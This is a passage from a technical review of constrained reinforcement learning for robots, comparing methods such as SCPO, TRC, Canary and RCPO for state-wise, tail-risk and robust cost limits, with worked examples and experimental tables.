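| Walker, 8 hazards | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

In the 2023 experiments, SCPO had a lower cost than CPO on all 14 tasks. Its return was within 4% of CPO's on every task except the one with eight pillars, where it was 9% lower. SCPO had the lowest cost of any algorithm on 12 tasks. On the other two, both with a drone, SCPO had a higher cost than an algorithm that corrects each unsafe action before the robot takes it.

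SCPO did much worse when the same group tested it again for the ASCPO paper. Its cost on the eight-pillar task was 12 times as high as before, and on that task and the swimmer task its cost exceeded that of TRPO, which had no limit. SCPO's return also fell to 1.26 on a task with one hazard and 1.46 on a task with one moving hazard, where most algorithms earned about 2.4. With two seeds, one failed run is enough to produce such averages. The robot may also have stayed in contact with a pillar, which SCPO does not penalize after the first step. For the walker, shorter training is a likely cause, since the runs lasted 6 million steps in 2024, compared with 30 million in 2023.

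ASCPO had or tied for the lowest cost on 15 of 18 tasks. This count leaves out the humanoid, because its published results repeat almost every figure from the robot arm's. The exceptions were the tasks with four and eight pillars and the swimmer with eight hazards, where seven algorithms had a lower cost. The paper's overall score exaggerates ASCPO's lead because it averages ratios such as TRPO's cost divided by ASCPO's, which become very large when ASCPO's cost is almost zero.

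Both sets of experiments use a limit of zero, which makes them a poor test of state-wise limits. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so a total of zero, a maximum of zero and an expected maximum of zero all describe the same policies. CPO, SCPO and ASCPO therefore had the same target behaviour, and the results show which training signal came closest to producing it. ASCPO's theory cannot apply at this limit, because E + kV can be zero only if the variance is zero. With a positive limit, CPO would let a policy incur all of its permitted cost in one deep intrusion, while SCPO and ASCPO would not, but neither paper includes that comparison.

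The main tables also report total costs, although the algorithms limit the highest cost. The SCPO paper plots the highest cost for only two robots, an ant and a walker, and that cost stays around zero for both. The ASCPO paper shows the spread of episode costs on four tasks, where ASCPO had the lowest average cost and limited the cost of the worst episodes better than the alternatives did.

The share of episodes with no cost is a more direct measure, because when the limit is zero, these are the episodes that meet it in every state. In the zero-limit benchmark by Wagner and colleagues, CPO had a larger share of them than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks and than TRPO-Lagrangian on six, though partly because it avoided the task. On Point Goal, the shares were 86% for CPO, 79% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 47% for PPO-Lagrangian.

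### Safety while the policy is still learning

SCPO and ASCPO both learn about hazards by encountering them. The SCPO paper notes that no algorithm can guarantee a strict state-wise limit during training without prior knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. It also strongly recommends a separate safety monitor for any SCPO policy used in a safety-critical application.

*Learn With Imagination* (2023) builds such a monitor into training. Its algorithm, S-3PO, replaces each unsafe action with a safe one before the robot acts. A policy trained this way might never learn to avoid danger, because the monitor always intervenes. S-3PO therefore also limits "imaginary" violations, which the policy's own actions would have caused without the monitor. The aim is to keep the policy safe during evaluation, when the monitor is removed.

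## Limits on rare, costly episodes

CPO limits the average cost of an episode, so a policy can meet its limit even if a few episodes have very high costs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran CPO-trained policies on Point Goal for 100 episodes each, with a cost limit of 25. The average cost was 19, but the ten worst episodes averaged 139 and accounted for almost three quarters of the total. A limit on the worst single state does not prevent such episodes either, because many small violations can add up to a high total cost.

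### Two ways to limit the tail

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. For α = 0.1 and 100 episodes, the estimate is the average of the ten highest total costs C. A CVaR constraint requires this average to be at most d.

A chance constraint instead caps the probability of exceeding the limit:

P( C > d ) ≤ α.

With α = 0.1, the chance constraint allows at most one episode in ten to cost more than d. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is the same as requiring the 90% quantile of cost to be at most d. CVaR averages the costs beyond that quantile and so is never below it, which means that a policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint.

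A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the CVaR constraint. If 5% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, the chance constraint holds for a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of 500. Jung and colleagues suggest that a maker of self-driving cars needs the chance constraint, to guarantee a limit on the probability of accidents, while an insurer setting premiums needs CVaR.

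Suppose a robot's total cost per episode has a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 15. The robot meets a limit of 25 on the mean cost, but its cost exceeds 25 in 37% of episodes and averages about 46 in the worst tenth of them.

CPO can limit the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes without any new theory. Because costs are never negative, that average is at most ten times the overall mean. Lowering CPO's limit from 25 to 2.5 would therefore keep the average within 25 for any policy that meets the lower limit. The lower limit is much stricter than necessary for a robot whose costs vary little, and most methods estimate the spread of costs instead.

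### TRC: CVaR from a mean and a spread

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, put a CVaR constraint into CPO's update. They assume that the discounted cost of an episode has a normal distribution, which gives CVaR a simple formula:

CVaR ≈ J_C + k √( J_S − J_C² ), with k = φ(z)/α.

J_S is the expected square of the discounted cost, so the square root is the standard deviation. φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and z is the point with a fraction α of that distribution below it. For α = 0.1, k is 1.755, which gives the 46 in the example.

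TRC trains a critic for the squared cost alongside the usual two. If an episode costs c now and C′ from the next step onward, its squared cost is

(c + γC′)² = c² + 2γcC′ + γ²C′².

The critic can therefore learn from one step at a time, using the ordinary cost critic's prediction for C′ in the middle term. This also gives a squared-cost advantage A_S, which measures how much an action raises the expected square of the cost from that state onward. TRC predicts J_S for a new policy much as CPO predicts J_C:

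J_S(π′) ≈ J_S(π) + 1/(1 − γ²) · E[ A_S(s, a) ],

with actions from the new policy and states from the old one, weighted by γ²ᵗ. It puts both predictions into the CVaR formula, takes a linear approximation and solves for the step as CPO does. If no step in the trust region meets the constraint, it takes a recovery step that lowers the predicted CVaR.

Kim and Oh prove that the true CVaR exceeds this prediction by at most a penalty proportional to the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. The penalty also has the standard deviation of the new policy's cost in a denominator, so the bound becomes infinite if that cost never varies. TRC drops the penalty on the grounds that it is small inside the trust region.

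That step is less safe than it was for CPO. CPO's surrogate has the correct slope at the current policy, so its error shrinks with the square of the size of the policy update. The surrogate for J_S has the wrong slope because A_S ignores costs the robot has already incurred. Suppose an episode always costs 1 at the start and then another 1 with probability q. Without discounting, J_S is 1 + 3q, so raising q from 0.10 to 0.11 raises it by 0.03. The surrogate predicts a rise of only 0.01, because at the second step A_S counts only the cost still to come.

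The mistake can reverse the sign of the predicted change. In this example, the standard deviation appears to fall from 0.30 to 0.28 when it rises to 0.31. At α = 0.1, TRC's formula would therefore give a fall in CVaR of about 0.03, whereas the correct standard deviation gives a rise of about 0.03. A smaller trust region does not help, because the error is as large as the change.

### TRC's results on simulated and real robots

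TRC still controlled costs well in experiments. Kim and Oh trained three Safety Gym robots to reach goals among eight hazards, with α = 0.125 and a limit of 0.025 per time step. Their cost rises smoothly as the robot nears a hazard, which gives some warning. They trained CPO with three limits between 0.005 and 0.025 and reported its best result. The table gives hazard entries per time step, and CVaR from the normal formula:

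| Robot | Mean, CPO | CVaR, CPO | Mean, TRC | CVaR, TRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Car | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Doggo | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.019 |

These CVaR figures are calculated by assuming that costs are normally distributed, so they can't test that assumption. For the point robot, a mean of 0.003 and a CVaR of 0.017 imply a standard deviation of about 0.0085. A normal distribution with those values would give more than a third of episodes a negative cost, which is impossible. For any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the CVaR would be at most about 0.025 for the point robot and the car and 0.028 for Doggo, so TRC's policies were at worst slightly over the limit.

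Kim and Oh also trained a wheeled Jackal robot in simulation and then drove it among real obstacles for ten episodes per method. TRC had no collisions and a return of 12.5. With CPO, the robot hit an obstacle in four episodes and had a return of 3.2. WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that also constrains CVaR, had no collisions but a return of −0.6. TRC did best here, although ten episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 26%.

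The paper's main result is that its method performs 1.93 times as well as the second-best method on average, with performance measured as reward divided by one plus the number of violations. A ratio of 3.91 on the Jackal raised that average considerably. The ratios on the three simulated robots were 1.55, 1.21 and 1.06.

### Reusing old data, and handling several limits at once

TRC discards each batch after one update. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) extends it to reuse data from earlier policies. Those policies visited different states from the current one, which makes predictions less accurate. The off-policy version uses new surrogates to reduce the effect of this shift and adapts its trust region to keep the new policy close to the recorded data.

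SDAC, Kim and colleagues' algorithm for handling several cost limits, keeps the formula J_C + kσ, where σ is the standard deviation, but estimates it with a distributional critic. For each state and action, this critic predicts a set of equally likely values for the future discounted cost. The average of these values gives the mean, and the average of their squares gives the second moment.

SDAC trains this critic on a mixture of targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ at each step, as in GAE. On Point Goal, raising λ reduced violations but lowered the reward, which Kim and colleagues attribute to noisier estimates.

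SDAC also has its own recovery step. With several limits, lowering one cost may raise another. If no step in the trust region meets them all, SDAC solves

minimize ½xᵀHx subject to e_i + b_i·x ≤ 0 for every cost i,
with e_i = min( √(2δs_i), c_i + ζ ).

Here c_i, b_i and s_i have the same meanings as in CPO's dual, and ζ is a small margin. The square root keeps each constraint from requiring a larger change than one step can achieve. If the solution still lies outside the trust region, SDAC shortens the step.

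Suppose H is the identity matrix, δ = 0.5 and ζ = 0. One cost has gradient (1, 0) and is 1.2 over its limit, and another has gradient (−0.6, 0.8) and is at its limit. CPO's recovery step for the first cost is (−1, 0), which raises the second to 0.6 over its limit. SDAC first computes the step (−1, −0.75), then shortens it to (−0.8, −0.6). This step lowers the first cost by 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged.

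Kim and colleagues prove that repeating this step meets every limit in finite time if the trust region is small enough. The proof requires the constraints to be convex, which they are not for neural-network policies. Convexity also rules out cases such as two violated limits with exactly opposite gradients, where the problem has no solution.

The recovery step was tested on two four-legged robots and a two-legged one, each with limits on balance, body height and footstep timing. SDAC met all three limits in about half as many steps as the next-best method. These runs used α = 1, which removes the spread from the constraint, so they test how well SDAC handles several limits, not how well it controls tails. On four Safety Gym tasks with α = 0.25, SDAC met the limit every time and had 44% fewer violations during training than the next-best method. Off-policy TRC was less safe than SDAC in most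 cases.

Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean cost can favour the worse of two policies. If one robot has a cost of 10 in every episode, its J_C + kσ is 10. If another has a cost of 10 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest, its mean and standard deviation are both 5, so with k = 1.755 its J_C + kσ is 13.8. The second robot would exceed a limit of 12 even though it never does worse than the first. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint is not a coherent risk measure, which would rule out such reversals. True CVaR avoids this fault, but they warn that the usual way of estimating it can destabilize training.

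### Cantelli's inequality in place of a normal distribution

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* also uses the mean and standard deviation, but without assuming a distribution. Cantelli's inequality is the one-sided version of Chebyshev's that ASCPO also uses. If an episode's cost has mean m and standard deviation σ, then for any limit d above m,

P( C ≥ d ) ≤ σ² / ( σ² + (d − m)² ).

For a mean of 20, a standard deviation of 15 and a limit of 25, the bound on the probability of exceeding the limit is 225/250 = 0.9, which is too loose to be useful. Getting the bound down to 0.1 requires a threshold of 65, three standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 65 only about once in 740 episodes.

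The threshold has to be that high because some distributions reach it. If 90% of episodes cost 15 and 10% cost 65, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 15, and the worst tenth of episodes averages 65. This is also the highest CVaR possible for that mean and standard deviation. TRC's constraint would thus hold for any distribution if its multiplier k were √(1/α − 1) instead of the normal value. The difference grows quickly as the tail gets smaller:

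| Tail fraction α | k, normal | k, Cantelli | Threshold in the example, normal | Threshold in the example, Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.27 | 1.73 | 39 | 46 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 3 | 46 | 65 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 7 | 56 | 125 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 9.95 | 60 | 169 |

The algorithm, which the paper calls Canary, imposes two constraints:

(1/α − 1)σ² − (d − m)² ≤ 0 and m ≤ d.

The second constraint is necessary because squaring d − m removes its sign. With a limit of 25 and α = 0.1, a robot with a mean cost of 85 and a standard deviation of 15 would satisfy the first constraint, even though its mean is 60 over the limit. At the same limit and α, a robot with a mean cost of 20 would satisfy both constraints only if its standard deviation were at most 1.7.

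Canary predicts the mean with CPO's surrogate. For the second moment, it adds the cost so far, y_t, to the state and charges each step

γᵗc_t² + 2y_t c_t.

The discounted sum of these charges is the square of the episode's discounted cost. In the earlier example, where the first step always costs 1, the second step has a charge of 3 if it is costly. The surrogate then predicts the correct rise of 0.03, which avoids the error in TRC. Canary subtracts the square of the predicted mean to get the variance, linearizes both constraints and solves for the policy update in closed form.

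The experiments allowed a 2% chance of exceeding the limit and used 30 random seeds. EcoAnt charges a four-legged robot for the energy it uses, Point Goal has the usual hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with costly squares. Here CPO limits the average of an indicator that is 1 if an episode exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. CVaR-CPO is a trust-region method that estimates CVaR with a distributional critic. All figures cover the second half of training:

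| Task | Method | Chance of exceeding the limit | Seeds within 2% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Point Goal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Point Goal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Point Goal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
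| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary was the safest method on every task and had the lowest return of the three. On Point Goal, CVaR-CPO stayed within the limit for as many seeds as Canary and had a higher return, although the difference is within the noise.

Canary did not meet its own constraint with any seed on EcoAnt or Point Goal. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on EcoAnt and 5.0 on Point Goal, but Cantelli's inequality requires 7 for α = 0.02. Most seeds still kept the actual chance of exceeding the limit within α, because the inequality allows for a worse distribution than the robots had. Assuming a normal distribution would have underestimated that chance by a factor of about 2 million on EcoAnt and 30,000 on Point Goal.

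### How many episodes reveal the tail

A direct estimate of CVaR uses only the episodes that fall in the tail. With α = 0.02 and a batch of 30 episodes, that is an average of 0.6 episodes per batch. An estimate based on an indicator has the same problem. The Cantelli paper shows that the relative variance of each estimate is roughly one over the number of informative episodes. For the mean and variance of cost, the informative episodes are all those with nonzero cost. If every episode has some cost, tightening α does not make these estimates noisier.

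That advantage disappears when a few episodes account for most of the variance. Suppose 97% of a robot's episodes cost 1 and the other 3% cost 200. Although every episode has a cost, 40% of 30-episode batches contain no episodes that cost 200, as in the earlier example of sparse costs. In those batches the estimated mean is 1 and the estimated variance is zero, so Canary would treat the policy as safe for any limit above 1. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution only when it is applied with the true variance.

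Other methods try to get more from the same episodes by describing the shape of the tail. Jung and colleagues fit a Weibull distribution, which can decay faster or slower than a normal one:

P( C > x ) ≈ exp( −(x/β)^κ ).

A neural network predicts β and κ for each state, and a Lagrangian method enforces the resulting quantile limit. After training, the policy met the required probability. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits generalized Pareto distributions, a standard model for extreme values, and replays rare episodes more often. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) keeps CVaR as its objective but adds gradients of quantiles, so all the data contribute to each update. A fitted curve can extrapolate beyond the worst recorded episode, but there is little data to support the extrapolation when a batch contains no high-cost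 episodes.

### When a safer tail costs most of the reward

Better estimates may not be enough on tasks with many hazards. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on Point Goal and Point Button, in 38 training runs. One used a distributional cost critic, and another raised the cost multiplier based on the ten most recent episodes. As the constraints became stricter, return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes on Point Goal still had an average cost of more than about 130, compared with a limit of 25.

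Costs were much easier to control on tasks with speed limits for running robots than on navigation tasks. With a quantile-based CVaR penalty, the worst tenth of episodes stayed within a cost of 25 for every seed on three of four running tasks, but on none of four navigation tasks. Versions without the CVaR penalty or without the method's special exploration also succeeded on the two running tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried them.

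Their explanation is that a policy can control its tail only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can stay below the speed limit, and all of the Half Cheetah's episodes were safe with high returns. On Point Button, only 7% of episodes were both. The results fit this explanation, but some other difference between running and navigation tasks could be responsible, since at least one method controlled the tail on every running task and none did on any navigation task. In a test with a single seed, the worst tenth of episodes on Point Goal averaged 41 with one hazard, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen.

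Tetteh and Fleming did not test TRC, which had low tail costs on a similar goal task. TRC's smooth cost also rose before the robot entered a hazard, while theirs was zero until a violation, so the two sets of results may not conflict. The Canary experiments agree better with Tetteh and Fleming's account. On Point Goal, Canary kept only 6% of the return that PPO earned without a limit, and CVaR-CPO kept 9%.

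## Limits that must hold when the environment differs from training

A robot can meet its cost limit in a simulator and exceed it in a real yard, even if the algorithm estimates every gradient and cost exactly. The cost return depends on the transition probabilities as well as the policy, and no simulator matches the yard perfectly. More simulator data does not reveal the difference.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it works, and incurs a cost of 1 because its motors heat up. At each step it can try to leave for a cooling station, where it earns nothing, incurs no cost and goes back to work one step later. The floor is slippery, so an attempt to leave fails with probability p. If the robot makes the attempt with probability x and γ = 0.5, its return and cost return are both

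1 / ( 0.5 + 0.25x(1 − p) ).

In a simulator with p = 0.25, the robot's cost return is exactly at the limit of 1.9 when it tries to leave on 14% of its working steps. On a real floor with p = 0.75, more attempts fail, and the same policy has a cost return of 1.97, which exceeds the limit.

### The worst case over a set of environments

An uncertainty set U contains the transition probabilities that a designer considers possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as all those that are plausible given the recorded data. If J(π, P) and J_C(π, P) are the return and cost return of a policy under transition probabilities P, the robust problem is to

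maximize min J(π, P) subject to max J_C(π, P) ≤ d,

where the minimum and maximum are over all P in U. The cost return in each environment is still an average over episodes, so this does not limit rare, costly episodes within one known environment.

If U contains the slip probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, the worst-case cost occurs at 0.75, where the robot has trouble leaving work. The worst-case return occurs at 0.25, where it leaves most easily. The best policy has x = 0.42, which gives a worst-case cost of 1.9 and a worst-case return of 1.73. The real floor has only one slip probability, so the two worst cases never occur together.

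Most methods assume that U is rectangular, meaning it allows every combination of the possible probabilities for each state and action. An algorithm can then find the worst case one state and action at a time. This assumption is pessimistic because U then includes a yard that is slippery only where slipping does the most harm. Without such structure, even approximating the worst-case cost is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, so an efficient general method probably does not exist.

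### Why a price on cost may no longer be enough

Lagrangian methods have their theoretical basis in strong duality, which means that in an ordinary CMDP, some weight ν on cost makes the best penalized score equal to the best return within the limit. The usual proof combines reward and cost into one reward, R − νC, whose total is linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* why this argument fails in the robust problem. The worst-case return and worst-case cost can come from different environments, where the same policy visits states at different rates, so no single set of visit frequencies describes both.

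The cooling example shows the consequence. It restates, in terms of cost, a counterexample from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The best price is about 2.45:

| Policy | Worst-case cost | Worst-case return | Score at ν = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try to leave, x = 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.755 |
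| Best policy within the limit, x = 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.727 | 1.727 |
| Always try to leave, x = 1 | 1.78 | 1.45 | 1.755 |

A method that maximizes the penalized score therefore prefers either extreme to the best policy. One extreme breaks the limit, and the other gives up return unnecessarily. The gap between 1.755 and 1.727 is small, but it is real. (Ma and colleagues print a gap of 21/22, for a requirement that no policy in their example can meet.)

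A random choice at the start of each episode would close the gap. If the robot always tries to leave in 45% of episodes and never tries in the rest, its worst-case cost is 1.9 and its worst-case return is 1.755. In a single environment, some fixed x would give the same cost and return. Here that x is 0.42 at one slip probability and 0.37 at the other, so no fixed x matches the random choice on both floors. Ma and colleagues cite a proof of strong duality for a different class of policies, so the result depends on which policies one allows.

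Gradient methods can get stuck at a suboptimal policy even with the right Lagrange multiplier. In a two-environment example from the 2024 paper by Kitamura and colleagues, the gradients for return and cost cancel at such a policy. An erratum has since withdrawn the near-optimality guarantee for the remedy that paper proposed. The 2026 paper shows that local optima can also occur without a cost limit. In its example, a policy with a worst-case total of 0.505 is a strict local minimum, although another policy achieves 0.1. It also proves that finding a near-optimal policy for the robust constrained problem can be NP-hard, even with rectangular transition sets.

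### RCPO: a trust-region step with two worst cases

Trust-region methods provide a more modest guarantee, a bound on the effect of each update. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) extends CPO's bound to uncertainty sets and uses it to build an algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO). The paper's constraint sets a minimum total for some benefit. The argument below reverses the signs to give a cost limit.

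Let P′ be the environment in which the new policy π′ has its highest cost. The old policy's worst-case cost is at least its cost in P′, so

max J_C(π′, P) − max J_C(π, P) ≤ J_C(π′, P′) − J_C(π, P′).

The right side compares two policies in one environment, so CPO's original bound applies to it when the old policy's states and cost advantages come from P′. But P′ depends on the new policy, which the algorithm has not yet chosen, so RCPO uses the current policy's worst-case environment instead.

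This substitution gives the correct slope if only one environment has the highest cost, but it can fail when two are tied. Suppose a policy has a cost of 5 in each of two environments, and a step lowers the cost by 0.5 in the first and raises it by 0.5 in the second. If the algorithm picked the first, it would predict a worst-case cost of 4.5, but the true worst-case cost would be 5.5.

Each update has five stages:

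1. Find the worst environment for cost. Starting from some P in U, the algorithm repeatedly changes the transition probabilities in the direction that raises the current policy's cost return. Whenever they leave U, it moves them back to the nearest point in it.
2. Find the worst environment for return in the same way.
3. Run the current policy in the second environment to estimate g and H, and in the first to estimate b and c.
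4. Take the TRPO step, x_r.
5. Move to the nearest point that meets the predicted limit:

x = x_r − max( 0, (c + b·x_r) / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) H⁻¹b.

RCPO's last two stages are PCPO's update with new inputs. In the two-parameter example, PCPO's step was (0.6, 0.71) for a policy 0.6 under its limit. If the same policy is 0.2 over its limit in the worst environment, and the gradients are the same there, RCPO's step is (−0.2, 0.71), which lowers the cost.

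The loss of strong duality does not affect this calculation because each linearized step is still a convex problem. CPO's dual solution would therefore also work with these inputs. The paper's printed formula for the RCPO projection is worth checking before implementation, because it gives the constraint gradient the wrong sign and omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the predicted change.

For large problems, Sun and colleagues describe the transition probabilities with a parametric model, such as a mixture of normal distributions, and adjust its parameters by gradient steps. The algorithm then needs a simulator that can run the altered dynamics. If its search comes within e of the true worst-case cost and the current policy meets the robust limit, the theorem bounds the new policy's worst-case cost by

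d + e + M/(1 − γ) · ( 3L + 2γε_C/(1 − γ) ) · √(δ/2), with L = √|A| / (1 − γ)².

Here |A| is the number of actions, and M is the largest ratio between the policy's visit rates to the same state in any two environments in U. With two actions and CPO's usual settings, the term in L alone allows an excess of at least 2.4 million, while the largest possible cost return is 200. For a robot with a continuous range of torques, |A| is infinite, which makes the bound infinite.

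The experiments are more encouraging, although they are small. Three used problems with few states and uncertainty sets defined by a KL radius:

| Task | KL radius | Required benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on coin tosses | 0.1 | 2.5 | RCPO met the requirement throughout training, PCPO did not |
| Chain of 40 positions | 0.15 | 6 | Both met it, but PCPO settled on a worse policy |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 0.1 | 0.7 | RCPO met it, PCPO did not |

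The fourth task was Point Gather with a limit of 0.1 and neural-network policies. Sun and colleagues disturbed the environment with Gaussian noise but did not state how much. RCPO met the limit and earned much more reward than CPO or PCPO. Because this advantage is in reward, the coin and lake tasks are the clearest evidence that the robust update improves safety.

### Worst cases made from recorded steps

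A real robot cannot practise in a worst-case yard. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, instead alter the data after collecting it. When the robot has moved from state s to s′, a small network proposes a different next state,

s + (s′ − s)(1 + u),

with u chosen separately for each coordinate to make the predicted future cost as high as possible. The cost critic learns from this altered state, so it predicts a worst-case cost. The average size of u stays near 2%. A second network lowers the predicted reward in the same way. The robot never makes the altered moves, so they add no cost during training.

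*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) uses a softer version called RAMU. It samples five values of u between −20% and 20%, sorts the resulting cost predictions and takes a weighted average. With the paper's settings, the highest prediction gets 46% of the weight and the lowest gets 6%.

Neither method uses a trust region, but CPO could use such critics. These critics would change only the cost gradient b, so a designer would also have to calculate the excess c from the critic's worst-case predictions for the starting states.

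Both papers trained policies in one version of each of five simulated tasks and then changed the physics. They varied the length of a pole on a cart by up to 25%, the torso length of a two-legged walker by up to two thirds, and the torso density of a four-legged robot by up to half. The limit was a cost of 100 in an episode of 1,000 steps. The table includes domain randomization, which trains in many versions of a simulator and limits the average cost across them, and adversarial training, where an opponent replaces 10% of the robot's actions with costly ones. Cost and reward are relative to ordinary safe training:

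| Training method | Tests within the limit | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case next states | 87% | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| RAMU | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as the test | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 88% | 0.28 | 0.95 |

Robust training did not lower reward on average, because policies trained for only one environment also lose reward when it changes. In the unchanged environment, worst-case training usually did lower reward. Adversarial training was about as safe as the worst-case critic in these tests, but its interventions raised the cost incurred during training. The difference between the worst-case critic and RAMU is harder to interpret because they also used different sizes of u.

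### A test on real robots

A weakness of domain randomization as a safety method is that a low cost in some environments can offset a high cost in others. If the cooling robot trains equally on both floors and keeps its average cost at 1.9, its cost on the more slippery floor is 1.95.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty to the cost to make up for this. They prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL_C/(1 − γ) · average mismatch,

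where L_C limits how fast the expected future cost changes from one state to another, and the mismatch measures how far apart the simulated and real next states are. Nobody can calculate the mismatch without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore runs each step in several randomized simulators and adds a multiple of the variance of their predicted next states to the cost. The policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree. Any algorithm for CMDPs can use the enlarged cost. As and colleagues used Lagrangian methods and a method that switches between reward and cost.

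Policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 were trained entirely in simulation, then tested in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. Domain randomization stayed within the limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on both real robots. SPiDR stayed within them on both robots, with at least comparable reward on hardware. On the Go1, RAMU at its default settings followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell.

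The variance can be low even when all the simulators share an error. If none of them models a loose joint, their predictions may be very similar for a movement that would make the real robot fall. In their safety proof, As and colleagues assume that the mismatch is bounded and the penalty weight is large enough. They say that the variance works best when the real environment is close to the simulated ones.

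### Choosing the set, and what lies outside it

A designer can base the set on measurements, such as the range of friction on the floors where a robot will work, or choose a radius around the simulator's probabilities. A radius is easier to judge when translated into physical terms. In the coin-toss task, where heads has a probability of 0.6, a KL radius of 0.1 allows that probability to fall to about 0.38, which turns a favourable game into a losing one.

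The type of uncertainty set matters as well as its size. One of the models that Sun and colleagues suggest multiplies the simulator's probabilities by adjustable weights, so an outcome that never happens in the simulator, such as slipping, still has zero probability in the worst case. Queeney and colleagues instead alter the next states, which can introduce outcomes that the simulator never produces.

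The robust limit is not guaranteed to hold outside the uncertainty set. Domain randomization may also give little protection if the training range is badly chosen. Policies trained with varying pole mass or ground friction did hardly better than ordinary ones in the tests that varied length or density.

Widening the set can leave no feasible policy. If the floor in the cooling example has a real slip probability of 0.9, the robust policy with x = 0.42 has a cost of 1.96, which is above the limit. Adding 0.9 to the set would not help, because even a robot that always tries to leave has a cost of 1.905 on that floor, which is still too high. The designer would have to raise the limit, improve the robot's grip or keep it off such floors.
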